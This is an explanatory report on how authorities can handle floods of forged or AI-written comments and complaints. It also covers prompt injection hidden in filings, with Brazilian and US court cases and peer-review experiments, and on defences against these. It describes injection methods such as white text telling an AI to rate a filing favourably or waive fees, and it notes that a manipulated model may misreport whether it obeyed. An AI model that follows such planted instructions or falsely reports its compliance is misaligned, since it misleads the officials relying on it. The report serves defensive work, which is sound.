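Authorities often do not know who sent a public comment. Until recently, the effort of writing limited how many comments arrived, though campaigns found ways around that limit well before language models were common. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by the broadband industry, accounted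 for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

A smaller flood of emails may have done more damage in Southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7-5 against rules that would have encouraged a shift from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments.

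The emails came through CiviClick, which has advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company and later took credit for the campaign. District staff became suspicious and contacted 172 people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

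Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes other oddities that staff noticed. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people.

The role of AI in this case is disputed. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, did not answer the newspaper's questions before its first report. He later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The district has not established that AI wrote the emails, though later coverage sometimes treats the question as more settled than it is. For the authority, whether AI wrote a letter matters less than whether the named sender consented to it. A letter is genuine if the resident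 named on it approved it and forged if they did not, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

A Californian bill, SB 1159, would instead let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI and make clear that an AI system is not a "member of the public", according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. If Clevinger is right, the rule on AI-generated comments would not have applied to the South Coast emails. It could also let agencies ignore a comment from a resident who used AI for help with English, depending on how the law defined "generated".

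It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. But Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalties on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue on both sides. Still, even a modest influence could have mattered, because the vote would have been tied at 6-6 if one member of the majority had switched sides, and reversed if two had.

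None of these accounts describes the district as using an AI tool to read the emails. Other authorities do. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, mention AI tools that analyse sentiment across large numbers of public comments in British planning consultations. Such a tool could report quite correctly that nearly all of 20,000 messages oppose a rule. The report would look more authoritative than a full inbox and would be no better as evidence of what residents think. (Comments can also carry hidden instructions to the model, which need separate defences.)

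### What five replies can show

Five replies are too few to reliably estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. Three of the five were denials, or 60%, which would correspond to about 12,000 emails. But even if the five were a random sample of all senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing would run from roughly 15% to 95%, or from about 3,000 emails to about 19,000.

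The two ends of the range are the true shares at which the result would become surprising. If just under 15% of senders would deny writing their comments, three or more denials in five replies would occur only 2.5% of the time. If just under 95% would deny it, three or fewer denials would be equally rare. Any share between these two is reasonably compatible with the replies the district received.

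The five people who replied were not a random sample, because the other 167 did not answer. People whose names were stolen may be angry and therefore more likely to reply. If they were three times as likely to reply as real senders, the 60% forgery rate among the replies would imply a true rate of only 33%. But a forged message may carry an address that does not work or belongs to somebody else, which would make real senders more likely to reply. If real senders were three times as likely to reply, the true rate would be about 82%. Without any assumption about the 167 who did not answer, anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172 messages could be forged, so the district was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

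If the three people remembered correctly and told the truth, their replies still show that at least some of the messages went out under the names of people who knew nothing about them. That is enough to justify an investigation, though none had formally begun when Takemura wrote.

Contacting more people in the same way would narrow the interval but leave the possible bias just as large. To estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points, the district would need around 96 replies, which would mean contacting some 3,300 people at its response rate of 3%.

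A better method is to pick 100 names at random and try to reach each person by phone, by letter and, if necessary, at the door. Suppose staff reach 80 of them and 48 deny writing. The forged share of the 100 would then be 48% if the 20 people not reached all wrote their emails, and 68% if none did. Sampling error would add to the uncertainty, but a board could still use the result. Staff should take contact details from a source other than the emails, because a forger can supply a contact address and then answer the staff's inquiry. Staff need to finish these checks before the vote.

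### AI-assisted complaints

Complaints are harder to treat this way because the number of them can indicate a problem. If 500 customers report the same unexplained fee, the regulator should look at the bank. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints to financial firms for a response and uses them to assess risk and set priorities, so a flood of complaints can distort any tool that learns from them.

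The numbers have risen very quickly. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints about credit reporting made up 88% of the 2025 total. The report links the increase to language models and AI agents that help "bad actors" send duplicate and spurious complaints, but it does not count how many complaints involved AI.

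In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB gave a broader list of causes: credit-repair companies that use the complaint system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for individuals, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores. It also reported that the three large credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Many of those complaints presumably had merit, but the figure is only a rough measure of how many, because companies have defined that category differently and a bureau may sometimes delete a correct entry because a dispute would cost more.

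The evidence of fraud is also weak. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, roughly 8% of those the CFPB sent them. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns. Either that bureau receives far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors or it applies the label far more readily, and the CFPB acknowledges that companies have used such categories differently.

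Independent evidence suggests that ordinary people account for much of the AI use. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran detection software on 1.1 million CFPB complaints from 2015 to March 2024. The share that was very likely AI-written rose from near zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% by the end. At first, the rise was steepest in areas where more residents speak a language other than English at home. The detector used a strict threshold and the data stop before the largest increases, so the share is probably higher now. But at about 10%, AI-written complaints could not alone explain a doubling in the number of complaints in 2024.

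Shin and colleagues also found that the writing changed the outcome. Firms granted some form of relief in 49.3% of the likely AI-written cases and 39.9% of the likely human-written ones. After adjusting for who chooses to use AI, Shin and colleagues estimate that AI writing raised the rate of relief by 6.9 percentage points. In three experiments with 1,010 participants in total, people playing complaint handlers were more favourable to AI-edited versions that contained the same facts.

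Shin and colleagues see this as good news because it helps people who write less well. It is probably good for honest complainants, but it also creates a risk for authorities, because anyone with access to a language model can sway a reader who responds to polished writing. A scoring tool trained on past decisions could learn the same preference. The authority can test for this by giving the tool several versions of one complaint, some clumsy and some fluent but all with the same facts, and checking whether the score changes.

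Schmitz and colleagues found a similar mixture in other public services. They collected 84 recent surges in 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. Most involved ordinary users acting in good faith, and a few were organised hostile campaigns. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, and their number rose in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The collection cannot show how common such surges are or how far AI caused them, because it includes only cases where someone had publicly blamed AI.

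### Defences and what they cost honest people

Authorities usually start with identity checks. In 2026 the CFPB began requiring two-factor authentication, so people who create an online account must confirm both an email address and a mobile number. It also added a notice telling consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. The authentication makes mass submission more expensive and lets the agency limit complaints per person, but it only confirms that someone controls a phone. The complaint may still be false or written by a credit-repair company.

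Whether such a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how many submissions are fake. Suppose it stops 90% of fake submissions and discourages 10% of honest people. If 60% of the 20,000 South Coast emails were forged, it would block 10,800 forgeries and lose 800 genuine messages. Applied to 6 million complaints of which 8% are fraudulent, it would block 432,000 fraudulent complaints and turn away 552,000 honest ones. The rates are invented, but an authority can and should measure its own before applying the check to everyone, by introducing it for a random half of users and comparing the two groups.

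Such checks turn away some groups more than others. Schmitz and colleagues note that added friction falls hardest on people who are poorer or less comfortable with digital services. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the CFPB's notices were a new hurdle for people seeking help. The center had argued earlier that the volume of complaints reflects real errors in credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

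It also matters who asks for the hurdle. The credit bureaus' trade association had asked for a prominent notice at the start of the complaint process, and also wanted two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. These are reasonable measures against fraud, but they also reduce the number of complaints against the association's members. The CFPB also has an interest in receiving fewer complaints, since it has proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40% from the level at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). An authority should ask for evidence of fraud from sources besides the firms that people are complaining about.

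Lighter checks are less of a burden but provide weaker evidence that a comment is genuine. In Planning Magazine, a planning consultant suggests asking commenters for a ZIP code, which protects privacy and keeps commenting easy. That would deter a careless outsider, but it would have done little at South Coast, where CiviClick worked from a database of more than half a million people in the region and could presumably have filled in the right codes. Sending a confirmation message to each named sender would be a stronger check, if the authority has contact details from another source. People who report wrongdoing by their employer need a separate channel that doesn't require a name.

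Grouping near-duplicate messages lets staff read a few from each group instead of all of them, and it requires nothing of the sender. Software converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups messages with similar numbers. Older methods compared wording, which people can easily get around by using a language model to write the same point in thousands of ways. Comparing meaning copes better with paraphrase, but it also groups people who independently hold the same view, so similarity doesn't prove that messages were coordinated. Even coordinated messages may be genuine, since people have always signed form letters they agreed with. Better grounds for suspicion are many messages sent from the same address or arriving within seconds of each other.

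The authority should not discard a group of similar emails after reading a sample, because one email in 3,000 may contain a new fact, such as the date of a leak. The software can search each group for specific claims that appear nowhere else. Repeated complaints from one person need the same care, because they may be spam or the company may still not have corrected the error.

Judging comments by their arguments instead of counting them removes most of the reward for forging names. If an agency needs to know whether heat pumps would overload the local grid, one engineering study is worth more than 20,000 emails repeating the same point. This approach suits technical rules and is close to what US law already expects of federal agencies, which must respond to significant points and do not decide by vote. Attackers can adapt by producing many plausible arguments backed by false evidence, so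 staff must check the sources of any claim that would change the decision. The polish effect that Shin and colleagues measured also influences people who judge arguments.

Some decisions should depend on how many people care. A board of elected and appointed members may want to know whether residents object to the cost of new heaters, and an instruction to ignore the number of comments would hide that from the board. Surveying randomly chosen residents measures opposition better than counting comments, even if none are forged, because people who write in are not typical of residents as a whole. A survey costs money and takes a few weeks.

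If honest demand alone exceeds what staff can handle, the authority has to ration its attention. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes two ways to do this without making people do more work. The UK's information regulator prioritises complaints about freedom-of-information requests by public benefit, and the British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly by lottery among applications above a quality threshold. Better prose gives no advantage in a lottery once an application passes the threshold, but people who submit more entries have a better chance. A lottery therefore needs a limit per person, which again requires checking identity.

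An authority running a public consultation can sensibly start by accepting comments freely, grouping them, reading them for new facts and verifying a random sample of names before the decision. The board should see the result of this check next to the total number of comments. Stronger identity checks can wait until the sample shows that forgery is common. For complaints that lead to money or a changed credit record, each false submission does harm on its own, so the case for checking every sender is stronger. Schmitz and colleagues point out that fees and access limits are quick to introduce during a surge, whereas a good digital identity system can take years, so an authority that hasn't prepared will probably end up with the measures that exclude the most people.

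## Stopping hidden instructions in submitted documents

A consultant who prepares a plant's hazardous-waste report can add a sentence in white text on the white page, telling any AI that reads the report to describe the plant as low-risk. An inspector who opens the file won't see the sentence, but the agency's language model will read it with the rest of the report and may act on it. Because this kind of prompt injection doesn't require falsifying any figures, comparing the report with the disposal site's records would not catch it.

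### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the agency's request to summarise a report, followed by the report itself, as one continuous text, and it produces its answer from all of it. Developers add markers that show which part came from the operator and which from a document, and they train models to give the operator priority. A trained model strongly tends to do so, but a sentence in the report can still work as an instruction. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, note that nothing in the design reliably makes the model treat outside text only as data.

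Programmers solved a similar problem in older software. A website can send a database its command and the customer's name separately, so if someone types a command into the name field, the database stores it as text instead of running it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, and that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

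A tool also cannot simply ignore every sentence that sounds like an instruction, because filings often contain remarks such as "see Annex B for the corrected figures". A model that ignores this remark will report the uncorrected figures.

A company can reduce its exposure by letting its model read only internal documents, but a regulator can't, because it bought the tool to read what outsiders send. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that AI tools usually extract the characters stored in the file and make little use of the letters' colour, size or position, unlike a person looking at the page. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, suggests a test anyone can do, which is to copy everything in a PDF into a plain text editor, where white text turns black.

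An instruction in ordinary type on page 140 of an annex will work just as well as an invisible one if nobody reads that page.

### The Parauapebas case

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a petition. They had used white text on a white background to instruct any AI to respond to the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever its user asked. Their client was suing for severance, overtime and hazard pay, in a claim worth about R$842,500. The judge fined the lawyers 10% of the claim, about R$84,250 ($16,000), which is half the legal maximum, and reported them to the bar.

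Accounts differ on who or what found the hidden text. The court that built Galileu, the AI tool in use at Parauapebas, credits the tool. According to the court's statement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu detected the passage, alerted the user and kept the passage away from the model, and the judge then examined it himself. Sagin credits the judge, who he says noticed formal anomalies in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the words. Both accounts could be partly right, since a judge who received an alert would probably change the colour to check it. But the court has an interest in saying its software worked, and even if it did, one success does not show how many hidden instructions the tool misses.

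It is also unclear whom the lawyers were trying to influence. In a Brazilian lawsuit, the defendant responds to the petition and challenges its documents, so the wording fits an AI used by opposing counsel better than one used by the judge. The court found that the lawyers meant to affect any AI system used "by the opposing party or by the court itself" (quoted in Zeller, *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*). The lawyers rejected the fine and said they had wanted to protect their client from AI (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). The case is therefore weaker evidence of attacks on official tools than headlines suggested.

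The hidden text had no known effect on anyone. The defendant never answered the claim, so the text had no defence to weaken. The judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document. Bush and Gray mention no appeal in their September 2026 discussion of the case, but it is uncertain whether the fine is final.

### Later cases in Brazil

Hidden text in a São Paulo petition was more plainly aimed at a court. It asked an AI to waive the court fees and grant urgent relief, which only a judge can do. A lawyer filed the petition in 2025, in a lawsuit against a bank, but the hidden text came to light only in May 2026. The court told Tavares that it had found the text through supervised use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said it was still trying to find out who had inserted the text, because many people work on its filings.

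In Ibirité, Minas Gerais, the opposing bank's law firm found a hidden command on all 20 pages of an appeal, instructing an AI to summarise in the claimant's favour. The judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100.

Penalties soon went beyond fines to suspensions. In Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 that a lower court had imposed on a lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). PB Agora's *Mantida suspensão de advogados que usaram prompt oculto de IA na PB* (2026) reports that a month later, the state's bar council upheld the precautionary suspension of two lawyers in an inquiry into hidden commands. The bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer before it received the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026).

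The Supreme Court also found hidden commands in a case and notified the bar and federal prosecutors in late September, according to Justiça em Foco's *Supremo identifica uso de comandos ocultos para influenciar IA em processo* (2026). Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that days later, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 for using prompt injection. The lawyer represented a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, and the command was aimed at the court's AI systems, according to Band's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/1 em R$ 5 mil*.

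These are only the attempts that somebody noticed, and most were crude.

### The Connecticut sanction

On 6 August 2026, a Connecticut judge issued what Bush and Gray believe is the first US decision to penalise prompt injection aimed at a court. A man representing himself had hidden instructions in tiny white type, telling any AI to agree with his filing. A person found them without using software. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that somebody at the court noticed more white space in two of his filings than in the others, but Bush and Gray credit the judge, who was reading the file on paper.

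The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling. But Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge as saying that he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling and an AI feature of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. That Brazilian ruling reproduces the hidden command word for word, so Gemini presumably processed the command during translation. Nobody has reported any effect, but an instruction in one court's file can reach another court's software this way.

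The plaintiff said he was auditing the court to see whether anyone read his filings. He kept hiding messages after a warning and said the later ones were a joke. The judge did not believe him and withdrew his right to file electronically. He can still pursue the case on paper and use AI to write his filings.

### What experiments in peer review measured

None of these court reports describes hidden text changing a ruling. Scientific peer review is the best source for measurements of the effect. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints by researchers from 14 institutions. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI, much like the Connecticut plaintiff's audit.

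Three experiments on hidden instructions found effects of very different sizes. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences and tested how instructions hidden in the PDFs affected the reviews. The instructions raised ratings by an average of about 0.35 points on the conferences' 1-to-10 scale. General instructions to be favourable had little effect on the content of the reviews, but instructions aimed at one part of the review form did change that part.

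*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect with older models. Hidden text raised the average rating by 2.65 points, from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested a range of models on papers from one conference and found that simple instructions raised the share of papers recommended for acceptance to as much as 100%. However, many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without hidden text.

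Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in experimental design. The models differ, and developers have trained newer ones to resist this kind of text. The instructions also differ, and specific demands seem to work better than general ones. If a model already praises nearly everything, hidden instructions can't raise its ratings much, and Zhu and colleagues found that their model overrated weak papers even without them. The outcome measures differ too, since a rise in average rating is not the same as a rise in acceptance.

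A regulator should care more about how many cases hidden text moves across the threshold than about how much it changes the average score. Suppose a tool scores plants from 0 to 10 and the agency inspects those above 7. If hidden text lowers every score by 0.35, only plants scoring between 7 and 7.35 escape inspection. If it instead lowers one score in ten, at random, by 3.5 points, the average still falls by 0.35, but every plant above 7 has a one-in-ten chance of escaping, even one with a score of 10.

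Hidden text still worked on ordinary chatbots in 2026. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in submitted papers telling any AI to include certain phrases in its review, so they could catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The phrases turned up in hundreds of reviews, and the organisers rejected nearly 500 papers by the reviewers responsible. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. It is also easier to get a model to add a harmless phrase than to reverse its assessment.

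### Separating visible from hidden text

The most complete official protocol against hidden instructions is *Nota Técnica N. 2635739*, approved on 9 June 2026 by the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees most of Brazil's courts. It proposes measures but does not impose them. Almost all of them would work for an agency that reads waste reports.

The defence begins before the model receives the document. Separate software extracts the text and records each passage's font size, colour, contrast with the background, position, and whether another object covers it. The software then sends the model only the text a person would see in normal reading. It puts white or tiny letters, hidden layers, comments and unusual file properties in a separate store, with a note of the page and the reason.

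CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, suggests filters that remove suspect text. Removing the text protects the model but destroys the evidence that someone tried to manipulate it. The national council's version is better because it keeps the text for investigators.

For the same reason, converting every filing to plain text is a poor defence. Conversion removes the colour and size of the letters, so a hidden sentence looks like any other. Sagin reports that Brazil's national repository of court records held about 3.6 billion documents in plain text in 2023, and argues that an audit could easily find hidden commands there. An auditor could search for suspicious wording, but would need the original file to prove that somebody had hidden it.

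Checking formatting catches only the tricks that the programmers thought of. A more general method is to render each page as a picture, read it with optical character recognition (OCR, which turns images of letters into text), and compare the result with the text stored in the file. If 30 consecutive words are in the file but not in the picture, a person could not have seen them, whatever method hid them.

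The comparison produces some false alarms. OCR misreads words, so the software should look for unbroken runs of missing text instead of counting every difference. Bush and Gray, who recommend this check, add that text layers from scanning and features for blind readers can be legitimate. A mismatch is therefore a reason for someone to look at the page, but it is not enough to support an accusation.

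A simpler option is to give the model only the text that OCR reads from the picture, so that invisible text never reaches it. But OCR makes reading errors, which matter in a table of quantities, and it may still pick up faint letters that a person would overlook. The national council wants tests to include images designed to mislead OCR.

Neither check helps against instructions in visible text, so the defences below have to deal with those. The Minas Gerais centre warns about instructions in image captions, references and the last pages of long documents, and about paragraphs whose first letters together spell out a command.

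### Narrowing the task

An attacker has fewer ways to exploit a model that must answer in a fixed format than one that can write freely. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça recommends such formats, which it calls response contracts. A summary, for example, might contain only the main facts, the requests, the disputed points and the uncertainties, each with the page that supports it.

For the waste report, the agency could ask the model only for the tonnes produced and the page where that number appears. Ordinary software then checks that the number is on that page, in visible text, and the agency's own formula can calculate the risk from it. The model's output has no field for an opinion, so a hidden instruction can't make it label the plant low-risk. An attacker could still steer the model to the wrong number, such as last year's figure, and it would pass this check.

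The council also wants software outside the model to block answers that don't belong to the task. If a summarising tool produced "I grant the request", for example, the filter would stop the answer and send it to a person. Such filters also catch passwords and confidential data. They work less well against slanted summaries. The council concedes that a summary shaped by a hidden instruction can look impartial, and calls output filters necessary but not sufficient.

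Requiring a page reference for each statement has a similar weakness, because it exposes invented facts but not omissions. If the model leaves out a paragraph about a leaking drum, every remaining sentence can still have a correct reference.

Another way to limit the model's freedom is to mark outside text as data. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft altered documents so that the model could distinguish their text from the operator's, for example by putting a special character between words. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from over 50% to under 2%. The method is inexpensive, but the attacks in the test were not designed to defeat it.

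### Keeping the reading model away from powers to act

A manipulated model that can only return a summary can do no damage beyond a bad summary, but if it can also search confidential files and send emails, one report could lead it to send a competitor's trade secrets to a stranger. Bush and Gray describe three things that are dangerous in combination: access to sensitive data, exposure to outside text, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reported in 2025 that let a malicious email make the assistant leak data from connected services without the user noticing.

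An agency's reading model will always see text from outside the agency, so it should not also have access to sensitive records or the ability to change agency systems. It needs the report it is reading, and perhaps the plant's earlier reports, but not the inspection schedule or other firms' records. A separate program that never reads the report can take the form the model has filled in and update the database.

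*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a stricter version of this arrangement. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads the outside text but cannot call any tools, and conventional software controls where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with provable security, a modest drop from the 84% completed by an undefended system.

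The proof covers actions and the flow of data but not what the reading model writes, so a hidden instruction could still produce a misleading summary. For many regulators that is the main danger, because the attacker's goal is a low risk score. Separation is essential for a tool that can act, but it adds little protection to one that only scores.

### Checking with a second model

A second model can look for instructions in the filing or check the first model's answer. The Minas Gerais centre suggests such "auditor" AIs. Chat-JT, an assistant that Brazilian labour courts use, already checks every interaction for attempted injection and warns the user when the risk is high, according to the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 9.ª Região's *1ª Reunião ordinária do Subcomitê de Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

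A checker adds more protection when the two models fail on different documents. Suppose a hidden instruction works on the first model 5% of the time and the checker misses 10% of those cases. Then 0.5% get through. But if the two models are closely related, text that works on one may well work on the other, and the rate could stay near 5%. The agency should choose a checker from a different developer. It should also have the checker compare the first model's answer with only the visible text, so that hidden text cannot reach the checker.

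Alerts also need a very low rate of false alarms. Users of Chat-JT at this regional court send more than 4,200 messages a day. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 42 false alarms daily. If two messages a day contained a real attack and the detector caught both, only one alert in 22 would be genuine, and staff would soon stop reading them. The 1% error rate and the two attacks a day are invented, but an agency can measure its own rates on a few thousand past filings before switching the alerts on.

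### Human reading

Brazil's courts must have a person review what AI produces, and the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 9.ª Região considers this the main protection. For the review to work, the person needs to see the visible page, the suspect passages and the AI's answer side by side. Someone who reads only the AI's summary sees what the attacker wanted, and white text can't be seen by reading the page.

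The Conselho Nacional de Justiça also warns that without logs, sources and marked passages, review becomes a formality, especially where the volume is high. An agency that receives 10,000 reports can't read them all, but it can read every flagged report and every one where a small change in the AI's answer would have changed the outcome.

Reading on paper worked in Connecticut because a gap on the page hinted at the hidden instructions, but a more careful author would not have left a gap.

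### Punishing attempts

Hidden text stays in the file, so an authority can find it long after submission. Spraying water near an air sensor, by contrast, may leave no trace. The São Paulo court found a hidden sentence about a year after the lawyer had filed it. An agency that acquires a better detector can run it over old filings, so a firm that cheats this year could still be caught later. The agency should therefore keep the original files and announce that it will scan them again.

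The penalty has to apply to the attempt, as it did at Parauapebas, because the agency usually cannot prove that the hidden text changed a decision. Identifying who inserted the text is also difficult. The São Paulo law firm did not know which of its own people was responsible, and a filing may include annexes that somebody else wrote.

The closest parallel to a regulator is the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners use an AI search tool. Bush and Gray point out that a third party can lawfully place a document in a competitor's application file. A rival could hide an instruction in that document, and an office that automatically punished the applicant would help the rival by penalizing an innocent party.

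Connecticut's sanction would also be hard to copy. The patent office charges $400 for filing on paper, and a regulator that receives thousands of electronic reports can't easily handle some on paper. The regulator can instead strike the document, open an investigation or inspect the site. Bush and Gray think hidden text could make a patent unenforceable if a court found that the applicant meant to deceive and that the deception decided the outcome. For a company with a valuable product, that would be far worse than the R$5,000 fine in the Supreme Court case.

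### When the tool finds something

If the waste agency's software finds white text in a report, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's protocol would have it take these steps:

1. Keep the hidden passage out of the text that goes to the model, and preserve the original file.
2. Record the document, page, type of concealment and time, with a hash of the passage.
3. Record the versions of the model and its instructions, the settings, the user, and the full input and output.
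4. Note the finding in the case file, where the parties can see it.
5. Leave any penalty to the responsible official.

With these records, the agency can run the report through the model again without the hidden passage and see whether the answer changes. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the agency should test both versions several times.

The council suggests introducing its measures in three levels. The first consists mainly of documentation, logs, human supervision and basic output controls, and courts don't separate suspect text until the second. This order is easier on courts with small budgets, but a court at the first level will have few ways to stop the attacks it records. An agency that reads outsiders' PDFs should start by separating suspect text.

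### The "defensive prompt"

A month before the national protocol, the CIJMG published a ready-made defensive prompt for judges to give their AI tools. It tells the model to follow only the operator and to ignore any instructions from the parties. If the model finds an injection, it must report the names and taxpayer numbers of the party and the lawyer, the full hidden text, and whether it followed that text. It must also draft a separate chapter that condemns the party, sets the fine at the legal maximum, and orders letters to the bar and criminal prosecutors.

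The opening part is worth having because it is easy to add and will stop some simple attacks. But it is in the same stream of text as the attack, so it should never be the only defence.

The model's report of hidden instructions is less reliable than it looks, because an instruction that influences the model can also distort its account of whether it obeyed. A good attack might also include an order not to mention the instruction. Software outside the model should therefore detect hidden text. Copying that text in full into the draft also exposes the next AI tool that reads the draft to the same instruction, so a reference to a stored copy would be safer.

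The drafted penalty should be removed from the prompt. It conflicts with the centre's own advice that judges must not let an AI weigh facts or evidence. The centre also says that the law requires a warning before this kind of fine, and suggests first asking the party whether the petition contains hidden text. A draft that already penalises the party skips that step, and a busy judge may sign it. The amount is another problem, because the maximum of 20% would have been about R$168,500 at Parauapebas, twice what the judge chose after considering that the text had done no harm. The drafted penalty also falls on the party, whereas that judge fined the lawyers because the client had no control over the wording.

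Galileu's builder took a better approach by having the tool report the technical facts without judging the conduct or proposing a penalty. The national protocol also leaves penalties to the judge, and it contains no defensive prompt. Even so, Acre's state court, the Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, adopted the Minas Gerais note in July, together with a federal court's security protocol, in its *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026).

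### How much risk remains

Developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Published defences often look stronger than they are because their developers tested them against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) designed new attacks for each of 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the original tests of most of these defences, attackers had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attackers were experts with time and computing power, which a small waste plant doesn't have but a large company's advisers might.

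Newer models resist these attacks better, but repeated attempts can still succeed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from tests against a set of strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded about one time in twenty, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. Its results for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, varied widely with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded more than half the time, even with extra safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so an agency should ask for the same figures for the model it uses, tested in a setting like its own.

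In the earlier example, a screening tool missed 20 of 200 violators before anyone tried to manipulate it. If 50 of the violators hide an instruction that works one time in twenty, expected misses rise only to about 22. If each of the 50 can make ten attempts and needs only one success, expected misses rise to 35. A firm that files once a year gets one attempt at the real tool, but it can first practise on a stand-in model as often as it likes. An agency should therefore plan for the higher figure unless it has tested its tool against people who had time to practise.

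## Limiting the gaming of scores and rules

A firm can also lower its risk score without hiding text or forging figures. Suppose an agency inspects every plant that produces more than 20 tonnes of hazardous waste a year. A plant that produces 50 tonnes splits into three companies on the same site, and each truthfully reports about 17 tonnes. The agency inspects none of them, although the site still produces 50 tonnes a year.

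The agency has to make the split less profitable or change the rule that rewards it. Comparing the reports with disposal records would not help, because every figure is correct.

### Improvement, avoidance, avoision and fraud

A plant can get under the 20-tonne limit in four ways, which call for different responses.

| Conduct | Example | Does the danger fall? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
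| Real improvement | The plant changes its process and produces 15 tonnes instead of 50 | Yes | Reward it with fewer inspections |
| Lawful avoidance | A plant turns down an order and produces 19 tonnes instead of 22 | A little | Accept it, or move the limit |
| Avoision | The plant splits into three companies | No | Rewrite the rule to count them together |
| Fraud | The plant reports 15 tonnes and produces 50 | No | Investigate and penalise |

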